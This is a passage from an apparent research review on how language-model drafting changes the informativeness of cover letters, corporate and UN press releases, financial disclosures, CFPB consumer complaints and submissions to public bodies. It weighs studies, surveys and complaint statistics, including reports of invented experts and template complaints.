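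Employers may not account for all of the shift. Workers with access to the tool already had better reputations, averaging 0.77 on the site's score compared with 0.59 for those without access. Access may also have raised callbacks by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile. If so, reputation would have seemed to matter more even without employers paying it extra attention.

Relying on reputation is a reasonable response for employers, since workers with better reputations were more likely to finish a job with five stars, both before ChatGPT and in 2024. But reputation reveals little about the kind of ability that showed in letters, and newcomers have none. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would pay about $87 more for a worker with a strong reputation than for a newcomer who seemed equally able, on jobs that typically paid a little over $100. A good letter was one of the few ways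 a newcomer could narrow that gap, and it has lost much of its value.

The damage would fall mainly on able newcomers. In the simulation, removing cover letters shifts hiring from able workers to weak ones within the groups employers can see, such as newcomers and established workers, much more than it shifts hiring between those groups. Newcomers as a group could therefore find about as much work as before, but employers would know less about each of them, so able newcomers would lose the chance to stand out and weak ones would be hired more often.

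There is no sign that employers stopped considering newcomers. After ChatGPT's release, newcomers' share of applications on Freelancer.com rose from 13% to 21%, and their share of the applications that employers appear to have considered rose from 8% to 15%. But the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and employers considered a smaller fraction of them. Applications from able newcomers may therefore have gone unread more often simply because there were so many applications.

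Cui and colleagues expect the loss of written signals to do more harm where readers have fewer other ways to judge applicants. Freelancer.com shows employers an unusually detailed record of past jobs and reviews, but a school-leaver or university applicant may have little to offer besides grades and a letter.

The résumé experiment shows that writing tools can also help newcomers, since everyone in it was new to the platform. The writing assistant made their skills easier to see without giving employers a reason to distrust their résumés. For markets where cover letters have already lost their value, Galdin and Silbert suggest contracts that encourage short trial hires. A small paid task would let beginners show their ability directly, although employers can try out far fewer applicants than they can read about.

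## Press releases from companies and the United Nations

Readers have more reason to rely on a press release than an employer has to rely on a stranger's cover letter, because an organisation puts its name to the release and may have to defend it later. A release probably keeps most of its value when a language model drafts it from real facts. Its tone is more at risk, as is journalists' trust in experts they have never met. Studies of investors have found mixed results, and most of them concern company documents other than press releases.

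### Facts, commitments and tone

Suppose a company announces that it sold 41,000 pumps last quarter, will open a factory in Leeds by June and is "confident" about next year. The sales figure is a new fact. Customers and shareholders can hold the company to its promise about the factory. "Confident" is a hint about what the managers expect, and an analyst may compare it with the wording of the previous release.

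A correct sales figure is equally useful whether a person or a machine writes it. Years before ChatGPT, the Associated Press used software to turn company releases, analyst reports and share prices into short articles. According to IR Magazine's *Automated earnings coverage leads to trading volume increase, says report* (2017), the researcher Ed deHaan found that these articles increased trading and made shares easier to buy and sell. Investors may have responded to the extra publicity rather than to new information, but the automated writing evidently didn't make them ignore the numbers.

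A commitment remains informative because the company is still responsible for it. Chiu (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting*, points out that investors can sue over misleading statements in mandatory reports and that regulators can impose fines. In 2017, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority penalised Tesco for a misleading statement it made to the market in 2014. An ordinary announcement carries less legal risk, but journalists can still check in July whether the Leeds factory has opened. A model can weaken the commitment, though, by rewording it to say that the company "continues to expand its manufacturing footprint", because nobody could then show that the company had broken it.

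The information in a release's tone is easier to lose. Suppose managers who expect a good year write "confident" 80% of the time, those who expect a bad year write it 20% of the time, and good and bad years are equally common. A reader who sees the word can put the chance of a good year at 80%. If a model writes "confident" in 90% of releases regardless of what managers expect, and they leave it in, that chance falls to 50%. The word stays informative if managers edit carefully enough to delete it when they don't mean it.

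In *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns*, Wu, Akin and colleagues (2025) found that the text of more than 138,000 earnings releases from 2005 to 2023 was as informative about the share price's reaction as the earnings surprise, the gap between reported and expected profit. The text includes facts, such as the loss of a big customer, as well as tone, so only part of its value to investors would disappear if every company sounded equally cheerful.

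Companies were also managing their tone long before 2022. Wu and colleagues found a self-serving bias in how managers described their results. Jiang, in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, reports that after researchers published a list in 2011 of words that count as negative in finance, companies whose filings had many machine readers began to avoid those words. A model's draft therefore often replaces prose that staff had already adjusted for effect.

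### What investors learned from AI-written disclosures

In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Blankespoor, deHaan and Li (2026) studied earnings press releases and four other kinds of company disclosure. They estimate that AI wrote up to 4.5% of the new text in 2024, far below the 16 to 24% that Liang and colleagues found on two newswires that year. The two studies used different methods, but lawyers and finance staff also check an earnings release much more closely than a product announcement. Blankespoor and colleagues found that filings with more AI text used language differently. This doesn't show whether investors learned more or less from them, and the studies that address that question use other documents.

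Giulia Redigolo of the Esade business school and Niccolò Marcarini studied more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of US company reports. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports that the number of AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. In the minutes after publication, investors traded less, and prices moved less and more slowly.

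Redigolo offers two explanations. Investors may find it harder to spot what is new in standard wording, or they may expect nothing new and stop reading carefully. The second would also hurt companies that still write their own risk sections and have something important to report. Workers on Freelancer.com similarly got less credit for letters they had tailored themselves.

However, a 38% rise implies that the detector was already flagging some sentences before ChatGPT existed. Most of those were presumably formulaic sentences written by people, and investors would react weakly to such sentences whoever wrote them. A company with no new risks to report may also be more willing to let a model update last year's text. In both cases, weak reactions would accompany high AI scores even if AI had removed no information.

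*More Than Human* studies earnings calls, in which executives present results and take questions from analysts, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In calls from 2015 to 2024, more AI-generated language was associated with larger market responses to earnings releases, smaller errors in analysts' forecasts, and a narrower gap between the prices at which traders buy and sell the shares. A narrower gap usually means traders worry less that someone else knows more. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less AI text. The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone, as the clarity view would predict.

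The study uses instrumental variables to argue that AI caused these improvements. This method requires something that changes how much AI a company uses and affects investors only through that use. If that assumption is wrong, the conclusion isn't supported. The detector problem applies here too, since any text it flagged from 2015 must be human writing that resembles a model's.

Both findings could still be right. An executive presenting results already has the numbers and may mainly need help explaining them. Someone updating a risk section has to work out what has changed in the business, and a fluent draft makes it easier to skip that step.

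*The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (Irons, 2025), a dissertation that used two commercial AI-text detectors, provides the most direct evidence about tone. After GPT-4 came out in early 2023, AI-like text became more common in executives' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions, which suggests that the detectors flagged AI-assisted drafting rather than a general change in how executives talk. The AI-like passages were more positive and expressed less uncertainty, and share prices tracked their tone less closely than the tone of other passages. Investors may have begun to discount confident language, but AI-like text was also more common at smaller, younger companies, whose tone investors may read differently anyway.

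### What journalists want from a release

Most companies have no traded shares, and the reader they most want to reach is often a journalist. Surveys of journalists come mainly from firms that sell services to the public relations industry. Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) covers 1,899 respondents in 19 markets, recruited in January and February from the company's own databases. In the survey, 66% of respondents said they often relied on PR material for story ideas, but Cision owns PR Newswire and so benefits when releases look useful. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents to the same survey opposed receiving AI-generated pitches or releases, 25% were neutral and 21% were in favour. Cision has less obvious reason to exaggerate this result.

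Journalists' opposition to AI text isn't evidence that they learn less from it. Their main complaint is about irrelevant pitches, a problem AI didn't create; 72% said that at most a quarter of the pitches they received were relevant to them. In a 2026 survey by Muck Rack, which sells PR software, 86% of journalists said some of their work had begun with a pitch, but 43% said they rarely got relevant ones, according to the University of Minnesota's summary, *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack’s The State of Journalism 2026* (2026).

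Language models could make this worse by letting senders produce more pitches. They could also tailor every pitch to the journalist's recent articles, as the Bid Writer tailored letters to job descriptions. A reference to one of those articles would then no longer show that the sender had read it.

In its survey a year earlier, Cision (2025) also found that 72% of journalists were concerned about factual errors in AI-generated PR content. The best-documented cases since then involve quotes attributed to people who don't exist.

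### Invented experts

Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, has listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who have appeared over 1,000 times in the British press. Its article *Named* (Waugh, 2026) explains that a link from a newspaper's website raises a company's position in search results, so the company gains even if readers learn nothing from the expert's advice. One nonexistent psychiatrist, said to work for an online sex-toy shop, was quoted dozens of times.

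For *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026), Press Gazette checked 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British newspapers. In 24 of them, nearly one in ten, the expert didn't exist, couldn't be traced online or was unnamed. Press Gazette chose these papers because they had published such material before, so the rate at other papers may be much lower. An expert who can't be traced may also be real, and a human may have written the quotation.

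One travel company admitted that its frequently quoted writer, Jessie Chambers, was not a real person. It said the comments drew on its staff's travel experience and people reviewed them before publication. If so, some of the advice may have been sound. But readers had taken Chambers's supposed experience as a reason to believe it, and there was no real Chambers to answer questions or lose her reputation over bad advice.

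Language models make it much easier to keep producing opinions for dozens of fake experts, though people can invent fake experts without them. Alex Cassidy, whose PR firm helped with the research, puts part of the blame on deadlines that leave journalists no time to check sources. Pressflow, a service that connects journalists with sources, noticed little AI use until about the second quarter of 2025. That October, a link on social media brought it 37 new sign-ups within a few hours, and it rejected 25 of them because it doubted they were authentic.

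PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) describes a British agency that contacted reporters through made-up publicists without telling its clients. One reporter noticed that a publicist's photograph had the watermark of a website that generates faces. The PR Council, a trade body for agencies, revised its guidelines (2023) in February 2024 to cover what to tell clients about AI, but guidelines do little to restrain an agency willing to make up publicists.

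Newsrooms have responded by relying more on who sent a release. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, has compiled a directory of PR agencies it trusts and is considering blocking all email from some others. Waugh (2026) reports in *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation* that Britain's two main PR trade bodies have urged journalists to check their membership registers. As when employers turn from cover letters to reputation, this can disadvantage newcomers, since a small firm with a real story but no established agency may find it harder to get journalists' attention. Reputation isn't a complete safeguard either, because Reach says some well-established agencies have also sent it fake quotes.

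### United Nations releases

UN releases depend on careful wording more than most company announcements do. Governments notice whether the organisation is "concerned" about an arrest or "condemns" it. If a model picks the word for its rhythm and nobody corrects it, readers may see a change of position that no official intended. Once they learn that this happens, they have less reason to pay attention to real changes.

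The United Nations' *Guidance for the use of newly available AI tools* (2025) announced that all staff could use GPT-4o and suggested it could help them "craft more effective communications". For peacekeeping missions, the United Nations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) sets procedures for making and publishing such content but does not cover most drafting and editing of written text. The UN Development Coordination Office's *In the Age of AI, Trust Is the Story* describes separate guidance on AI in communications for the UN's country teams and presents it as a way to protect credibility.

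No study seems to have tested whether readers learn more or less from UN press releases when they contain AI text. The estimated share of AI text was highest among UN teams in Latin America and the Caribbean, at about 20%, according to The Decoder's *New study maps rapid rise of AI-driven writing across professional sectors*. Many people there work mainly in Spanish or Portuguese, so the models may be helping them report in English what they already know, but the estimate can't show whether this explains the higher share.

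### The case for drafting with a model

Without an AI draft, a small office may publish a release late or not at all. Suppose two people in a country office learn that a flood has displaced 12,000 households. If a model helps them publish the figure on the second day instead of the fifth, aid agencies can use it while they are still deciding where to send supplies. Any loss of nuance in the prose would matter little. The UN's communications department is short of money, and its head has described having to find creative ways to work through a persistent cash crisis, according to the United Nations' *Department of Global Communications Shapes Healthy, Reliable ‘Information Ecosystem’, Says Under-Secretary-General*.

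Companies also hope to save time. The chip-component maker ON Semiconductor increasingly uses AI to draft its financial reports, according to Controllers Council's *Meet the CFO's New Writing Partner*. The company's finance chief says it has reached the stage of "Write the whole section for me", as quoted by Slack-Jorgensen (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*. Investors would benefit if they got the figures sooner, but a company that spends less time writing may also spend less time considering what it should disclose.

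Much of the prose that models replace was never very informative. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) notes that US regulators had repeatedly complained about boilerplate in the section of annual reports where managers discuss results. A similar weakness in press releases is the quotation from an executive who is "thrilled" about a new product. When Cision asked journalists in 2026 what they wanted more of, 47% chose data or research and 19% chose quotes from spokespeople. If a model writes that kind of quotation and staff use the time saved to find better figures, journalists benefit. No one appears to have measured how often staff do this.

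### A test that could settle it

A newswire could offer an AI drafting tool to a random half of its listed clients before their next earnings release and keep the notes every company supplied. Researchers could then compare releases from companies with similar earnings surprises. Experiments on this scale are possible, since *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* describes a randomised trial with 4,049 listed Chinese companies, which tested how managers answered questions when they believed an AI system was asking.

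The immediate change in share price wouldn't be enough to show whether a release was informative, because a misleading release can move the price just as much. If a 4% rise mostly disappears when the next results come out, investors were reacting to flattering prose. Researchers would therefore need to follow prices for at least another quarter and check whether the word "confident" still predicted better profits in the group with the tool.

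Researchers could also measure how much each release added to what was already public. *Executives vs. Chatbots* does this for earnings calls by putting analysts' questions to several chatbots and comparing their answers with the executives'. A larger difference presumably means that the executive contributed more new information, and the measure strongly predicts how easily investors can trade the shares. For a press release, a model could write its own version from information that was already public, and researchers could count the correct facts that appear only in the company's version.

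UN offices and small private firms have no publicly traded shares, so researchers can't use share prices to study their releases. They could instead give journalists human-written and AI-written releases based on the same notes, then check which facts reach the published articles and how many of those facts are correct.

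## Consumer complaints about financial firms

Consumers seem more likely to get relief from a company when a language model writes their complaint to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Experiments suggest that better wording helps even when the facts stay the same. But the evidence doesn't show whether language models mainly help people with good claims who write badly or people with weak claims. The number of complaints quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, mostly because of disputes over credit reports. The total is now a poor guide to company misconduct, whether or not language models caused the rise.

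### What the database records

The CFPB leaves the company to answer each complaint and doesn't decide who is right. The company has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it needs more time. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Private Education Loan Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026) notes that the CFPB verifies only that the person complaining has a relationship with the company, not that the allegations are true.

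The company also chooses how to label the result. In the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), monetary relief means a measurable payment to the customer. Non-monetary relief covers steps such as correcting a credit report, restoring access to an account or stopping unwanted calls. "Closed with explanation" means the customer got an answer but no relief.

In 2025, fewer than 1% of complaints ended in a payment and 37% in non-monetary relief. Customers got money in 10% of complaints about bank accounts but in only 0.02% of those about credit reports. Another 40% of credit report complaints ended in non-monetary relief. Most complaints are about credit reports, so "relief" usually means a changed report rather than a refund. Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer studied nearly two million complaints filed since 2014 and found an average payout of $1,470 per successful complaint, according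 to Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database*.

Until 2026, the Bureau also published customers' own accounts of what happened, called narratives, with their consent. Journalists used these to find and support stories, and the writing didn't have to be polished to be useful to them. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, quotes one customer's complaint about a tribal lender: "THIS IS THE TEXTBOOK DEFINITION ON LOANSHARKING". Tal (2026) argues in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake* that financial companies relied on the narratives too.

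Bank customers also seem to react to published complaints. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, found that banks under CFPB supervision lost uninsured deposits when customers complained about them, and responded by offering higher interest rates.

### Which relief figures are right

Shin and colleagues analysed 1,134,512 complaints with published narratives, filed between March 2015 and March 2024. They compared complaints that a commercial detector scored as at least 99% likely to be AI-written with those it scored at 5% or less. Among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief in 49.3% of the high-scoring group and 39.9% of the low-scoring group.

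Later papers quote different figures, taken from earlier drafts. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives 56% against 37%, while *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 42.9% against 36.4%. All of these figures are meant to measure the share of complaints that ended in either kind of relief.

| Version of the study | Complaints compared | Relief, likely AI | Relief, likely human |
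|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently the first draft, 2023 | From a set of over 780,000 | 42.9% | 36.4% |
| Draft of February 2024 | 150,908, filed December 2022 to October 2023 | 56.3% as printed | 36.5% |
| Published article, 2026 | 244,407, filed December 2022 to March 2024 | 49.3% | 39.9% |

The February 2024 draft of Shin and Kim (2023), *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment*, gives 56.3% as the share of AI-written complaints that got relief, which is probably an error. The paper's own regression puts the log-odds of relief at −0.551 for human-written complaints and 0.297 higher for AI-written ones, which convert to 36.6% and 43.7%. The draft seems to have printed the share of AI-written complaints that did not get relief. With that corrected, the gap was about 7 percentage points in both drafts and 9.4 in the published article, which covers five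 more months.

### Correcting for who uses a model

People who use a language model may have different problems from people who don't. When Shin and colleagues adjusted for when complaints were filed and for about 200 types of issue, the gap between the two groups shrank from 9.4 points to roughly five.

Shin and colleagues then used instrumental variables, as the study of earnings calls did, to try to correct for differences that the records don't show. Their instruments were how many households in each neighbourhood had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted the use of language models. They estimate that using a model raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Before ChatGPT, neither instrument predicted relief, which supports the assumption that they affect relief only through the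 use of models.

However, the estimate's precision probably comes from ordinary comparisons between complaints and from the assumed form of the statistical model. It can't come from the instruments, which explain very little of the variation in who used a language model. By a rough calculation, a conventional estimate that relied on them would have a margin of error of tens of percentage points. The 6.9-point estimate is therefore closer to another adjusted comparison than to the result of a natural experiment.

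The main regressions also don't adjust for which company the complaint was about. If people who used models happened to complain about more generous companies, the regressions would overstate how much the models helped. This bias could be large. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, studied 176,942 complaints about bank accounts and found that the company predicted the response better than the issue, the type of account or the state did. Bank of America typically gave monetary relief in 30 to 50% of cases, and Capital One in fewer than 15%.

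Copied letters are another problem. If 500 people submit the same ChatGPT-drafted letter and a credit bureau deletes the disputed item for most of them, a single successful template will look like strong evidence that AI writing works.

### Rewriting the same complaint

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers can change a complaint's wording while keeping its facts the same. Shin and colleagues first checked whether ordinary people's judgements resembled those of companies. They asked 216 participants to imagine handling complaints from before 2022 and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Complaints that had actually led to a payment scored 4.75 on average, and the others 4.20.

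The researchers then had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional. Editing raised the rating by 0.31 points in the first experiment, with 301 participants, and by 0.32 points in the second, with 303 people who had worked in finance. In the third, 406 people with finance experience rated 50 other complaints and edited versions of about the same length, and editing raised the rating by 0.17 points.

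These effects are large compared with the difference between complaints that companies had paid and those they hadn't. That difference was 0.53 points after adjusting for differences between raters, and the effects of rewriting were between a third and three-fifths as large. But participants had only the text to go on. A bank employee can also look at the account, so wording should matter less when the records settle the question.

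Whether a complaint was written with a language model may matter less when nobody reads it closely. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, sent some nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times each.

The experiments don't show why rewriting helped. Participants may have understood the facts better, as the clarity view would predict, or they may have taken polished prose as a sign that the customer was credible or likely to persist. Asking ChatGPT to improve clarity, coherence or professionalism improved all three, so comparing the edits can't show which explanation is right.

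### Two customers with the same loss

Suppose a bank's mistake costs Maria and Tom $300 each. Maria explains it well and gets her money back. Tom leaves out the order of events, and the bank turns him down. If a language model helps Tom write as clearly as Maria and he gets a refund too, the outcome depends on what happened instead of on who can write well. But a customer who caused their own loss could use the same model to write an equally convincing complaint. If the bank refunds that customer too, the outcome depends less on what happened.

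A higher relief rate isn't enough to distinguish the two. In an invented example, a bank receives 100 valid complaints, half of them badly written, and 100 weak ones. It pays 30 of the 50 well-written valid complaints, 20 of the 50 badly written ones and 20 of the 100 weak ones. Then 50 people start using a model, which raises their chance of a refund by 20 percentage points.

| Who uses the model | Refunds for valid claims | Refunds for weak claims | Share of refunds that go to valid claims |
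|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| The 50 valid claimants who write badly | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 50 of the weak claimants | 50 | 30 | 63% |

In both cases, the model's users gain 20 points and the bank pays ten more refunds. Someone who sees only the refunds can't tell whether the bank's decisions have become more accurate or less.

Shin and colleagues also estimate that people who used a language model would otherwise have been less likely than others to get relief, and they conclude that language models act as an "equalizer". That estimate depends on the same statistical model as the 6.9 points. Even if it is right, weak claims would explain the lower chance of relief just as well as good claims written poorly.

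Wang and colleagues found that the share of bank-account complaints ending in a payment fell at most of the big institutions between 2018 and 2026. At JPMorgan Chase, it dropped from about 35–45% to below 15%. If banks were paying many weak claims because the complaints were polished, the share might have risen instead. But the fall began years before ChatGPT and the mix of complaints also changed, so the overall trend could hide an effect of polished writing in either direction.

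The database has no independent record of who was right, or sometimes even of simpler facts. About 90% of people who complained about a credit bureau said they had already disputed the problem with it. According to the CFPB, Experian's records showed earlier disputes at about that rate or higher in 2024 and early 2025, but Equifax confirmed only around 37% of the disputes people reported and TransUnion around 30%. Many people who complained about Equifax and TransUnion may have been mistaken or lying, or the bureaus may keep different records.

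The third rewriting experiment could provide a partial test, because its complaints came from the set with known outcomes. If rewriting raised ratings more for complaints that companies had paid, it would have helped readers to tell the two kinds apart. A stronger test would have independent reviewers decide each claim from the account records, then compare their decisions with the company's response to the original and the rewritten complaint. (*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) varies style in a similar way, but with language models as the judges.)

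### Why complaints multiplied

Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes a fivefold rise in complaints to ordinary people using AI. A rise of that size is plausible. The CFPB's latest annual report gives no total for 2022, but if it was midway between the 2021 and 2023 totals, complaints rose almost exactly fivefold from 2022 to 2025.

| Year | Complaints received | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
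|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | – |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

The cause is much less clear. Complaints nearly tripled in the two years to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so language models can't have started the trend. Growth then slowed, and the steepest rise began more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Language models could have contributed to that rise as they improved and more people tried them.

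Credit reporting accounts for about 90% of the growth in complaints since 2019. In 2025, complaints about credit reports were 182% above their average for the previous two years, compared with 69% for checking accounts and 38% for general-purpose credit cards. This gap suggests that easier writing is not the main cause of the growth, since ChatGPT can describe an overdraft fee as easily as an error in a credit report.

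Differences between states also suggest that something besides language models affects the number of complaints. Based on 2020 census populations, people in Georgia filed about 29 times as many credit-reporting complaints per head in 2025 as people in Vermont, but only a little over four times as many about bank accounts. People in both states can use ChatGPT. Georgians may have more trouble with their credit, but a gap that large looks more like the result of organised filing.

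The Bureau has long pointed to credit-repair firms, which charge people to get negative items removed from their credit reports, and to social media influencers who teach followers to do it themselves. It described their growing use of the complaint system in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. Filing is free, and a deleted debt can make it easier to get a loan or rent a flat, so even someone whose negative report is accurate has a reason to file. Most of the narratives published for 2025 contain word-for-word copying, which fits this explanation well because people can share a template without using a language model.

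The CFPB's counting method also inflates the total. Since 2017, a person has been able to complain about up to four companies in one session, and each counts as a separate complaint. One disputed debt can produce four complaints, one about each of the three credit bureaus and one about the lender. The CFPB reports that people now name more companies per session and return to complain more often, although the number of people complaining has also risen.

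The number of improper complaints is hard to estimate. In 2025, companies returned about 470,000 complaints because they suspected fraud and 63,000 because an unauthorised third party was involved, together about 9% of those they received. One credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns, so the figure may depend mostly on that bureau's policy. But companies can easily miss complaints that a credit-repair firm files in its client's name.

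The CFPB nevertheless writes that language models and AI agents "empower bad actors to flood the system". Its report shows only that complaints increased at about the same time as the technology arrived, and it doesn't count the complaints that used AI. Chen's opposite claim, that ordinary people are responsible, is no better supported. The most likely explanation is that credit-repair firms and shared templates drove most of the growth, and that language models made both easier to use.

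Language models may be especially useful for disguising template complaints. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and that the CFPB has raised the use of ChatGPT in this context. A person whose copied letter would be rejected can ask a model to reword it.

### Complaint counts as a warning

A regulator watching for misconduct needs to notice when complaints about a company rise unusually fast. Suppose a fault in a lender's software produces 300 extra complaints in a month. That increase is easy to notice if the lender's monthly total normally varies by about 100, but hard to detect if campaigns by credit-repair firms make the total vary by 1,000, even though all 300 complaints are true and clearly written. The CFPB acknowledges that fraudulent complaints make it harder to assess risk at companies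 and decide where to act.

Analysts can remove exact copies of complaints and count what remains. Language models make it harder to count independent complaints, because 300 rewordings of one template look much like 300 separate accounts of the same problem.

Some complaint data can still help identify real problems. The surge is mostly in complaints about credit reports, so a rise in complaints about bank accounts or mortgages is easier to interpret, though publicity can also cause one. For example, complaints about checking accounts jumped in early 2025 after the Bureau announced several enforcement cases. Companies' responses are also informative. In 2025, companies failed to answer 31% of student-loan complaints on time, compared with fewer than 1% of complaints overall. That late-response rate would deserve investigation whether or not people used language models to write the complaints.

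### New rules for filing and publishing

By March 2026, the CFPB was telling people to dispute errors with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB, and it planned new checks on who was filing. It announced further changes to the complaint process on 24 June (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, 2026). *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB blamed credit-repair firms and influencers.

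Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, calls the requirement to file a dispute before complaining an apparent "effort to stifle complaints" and says that the law creating the CFPB doesn't require it. The requirement may also screen out the wrong people. In Spence's theory, an extra step separates good claims from bad only if it is harder for people with bad ones, but a credit-repair firm can send disputes in bulk, while someone with a real error and little free time may give up. Identity checks address the problem more directly. A fall in complaints after the change wouldn't show that credit reports had become more accurate.

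On 14 August 2026, the Bureau said it would stop publishing the narratives because they gave only one side (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the Bureau is also withdrawing its charts of the data, and that consumer advocates warn the public will find it harder to see patterns of misconduct. Pluta, a former director of the Bureau's complaints office, argues in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026) that the decision hurts consumers.

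The narratives were one-sided and unverified, but so are the complaints behind any count. Outsiders could use the text to see when hundreds of complaints were copies, or when dozens of people had described the same fault in different words. Without it, researchers can't repeat the relief study on complaints written with newer models or find out whether companies have learned to discount such complaints.

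## Complaints, information requests and consultation responses sent to public bodies

Councils, ombudsmen and courts usually have to deal with whatever people send them, whereas an employer or a journalist can ignore most of what they receive. Many of these public bodies now report more submissions, or longer ones, and think language models are the reason. Where the counts are good enough to check, the number of complaints that officials found justified rose much more slowly than the total. Officials also treat the number of consultation responses partly as a measure of public opinion, which can mislead them now that one campaign can produce thousands of letters that all look different.

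### How widespread the problem is

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "flooding" as an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. They looked for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and justice. A language model suggested 2,288 services to examine and searched the web for evidence, and a person reviewed what it found.

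A case entered the dataset only if AI could plausibly have made submitting easier, demand had changed in a way consistent with this, and the government body or another reputable source had publicly blamed AI. Eighty-four cases from 11 jurisdictions met these conditions. Officials blamed AI in 69% of them. In 87%, the cause was that AI made text easier to produce, though people still submitted it by hand. The number of submissions rose in 60% of cases and their length or complexity in 90%; both rose in half.

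Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these surges or that the dataset shows how common flooding is. They searched only for positive cases, and just 25 of those cases have yearly counts. Some of the counts were rising before ChatGPT came out. The dataset also favours services that accept free text, because officials can recognise a model's style there but not in a tick-box form.

Officials in many countries could have wrongly attributed the rise in complaints to AI for the same reasons. They read the same news about AI, and a council that is getting more complaints has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve its own services. This weakens the argument that AI must be the cause because so many officials would not have made the same mistake independently. Reports that letters have become longer and more legalistic are more convincing than reports that their number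 has grown, because officials can see those changes in the letters themselves.

In Wales, Rhondda Cynon Taf Council noted in an annual report that it had received more complaints in which AI use seemed likely (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Newport's council, also in Wales, describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Neither observation shows whether the complaints were justified, because a flood of complaints can strain the staff who read them just as much when all of them are true.

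### Complaints about English councils

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman takes complaints that people in England couldn't settle with their council or care provider. If it investigates and finds fault, it upholds the complaint. The table compares figures from the Ombudsman's *Review of Local Government Complaints 2024-25* with the next year's figures, which come from Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*.

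| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 20,773 | 27,625 | +33% |
| Complaints decided | 19,660 | 22,006 | +12% |
| Complaints investigated | 4,298 | 4,335 | +1% |
| Complaints upheld | 3,552 | 3,707 | +4% |
| Upheld, as a share of investigations | 83% | 86% | |
| Upheld, as a share of decisions | 18% | 17% | |

Ombudsmen usually publish the share of their investigations that find fault. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) gives rates of 71 to 86% for four British schemes and takes them as a sign that the growing number of complaints reflects real failings. But ombudsmen choose which complaints to investigate, so if they received 10,000 baseless complaints and rejected them all at the first reading, this rate wouldn't change.

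Scotland is an extreme case. *Statistics 2025-26* reports that the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO) closed 6,075 complaints, only 163 of them after a full investigation. It fully or partly upheld 81% of those 163, but we can infer almost nothing from that rate about the other 5,900.

The uphold rate also depends on an ombudsman's procedures. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman upheld 54% of its detailed investigations in 2016–17, according to The MJ's *Local government complaints increase*. The ombudsman's *Cornwall Council* page says that a change of process in 2022–23 helped to raise the rate, and advises against comparing a council's rate with those of earlier years.

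The share of all decisions that upheld a complaint is a better guide, and it fell slightly. In 2025–26, the ombudsman made 2,346 more decisions than the year before and upheld 155 more complaints, or about one for every 15 extra decisions. The year before, it upheld one complaint for every five or six decisions overall.

This suggests that the extra complaints were weaker on average, but a staff shortage could produce the same pattern. The number of investigations hardly changed, perhaps because the office couldn't do more. If so, it would have upheld few of the extra complaints however good they were. It also received about 5,600 more complaints than it decided, and nobody knows how many of those are sound. To test whether LLM-assisted complaints are weaker, the ombudsman could investigate a random sample of the complaints it would normally reject, then compare the results for letters that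 look LLM-assisted and letters that don't.

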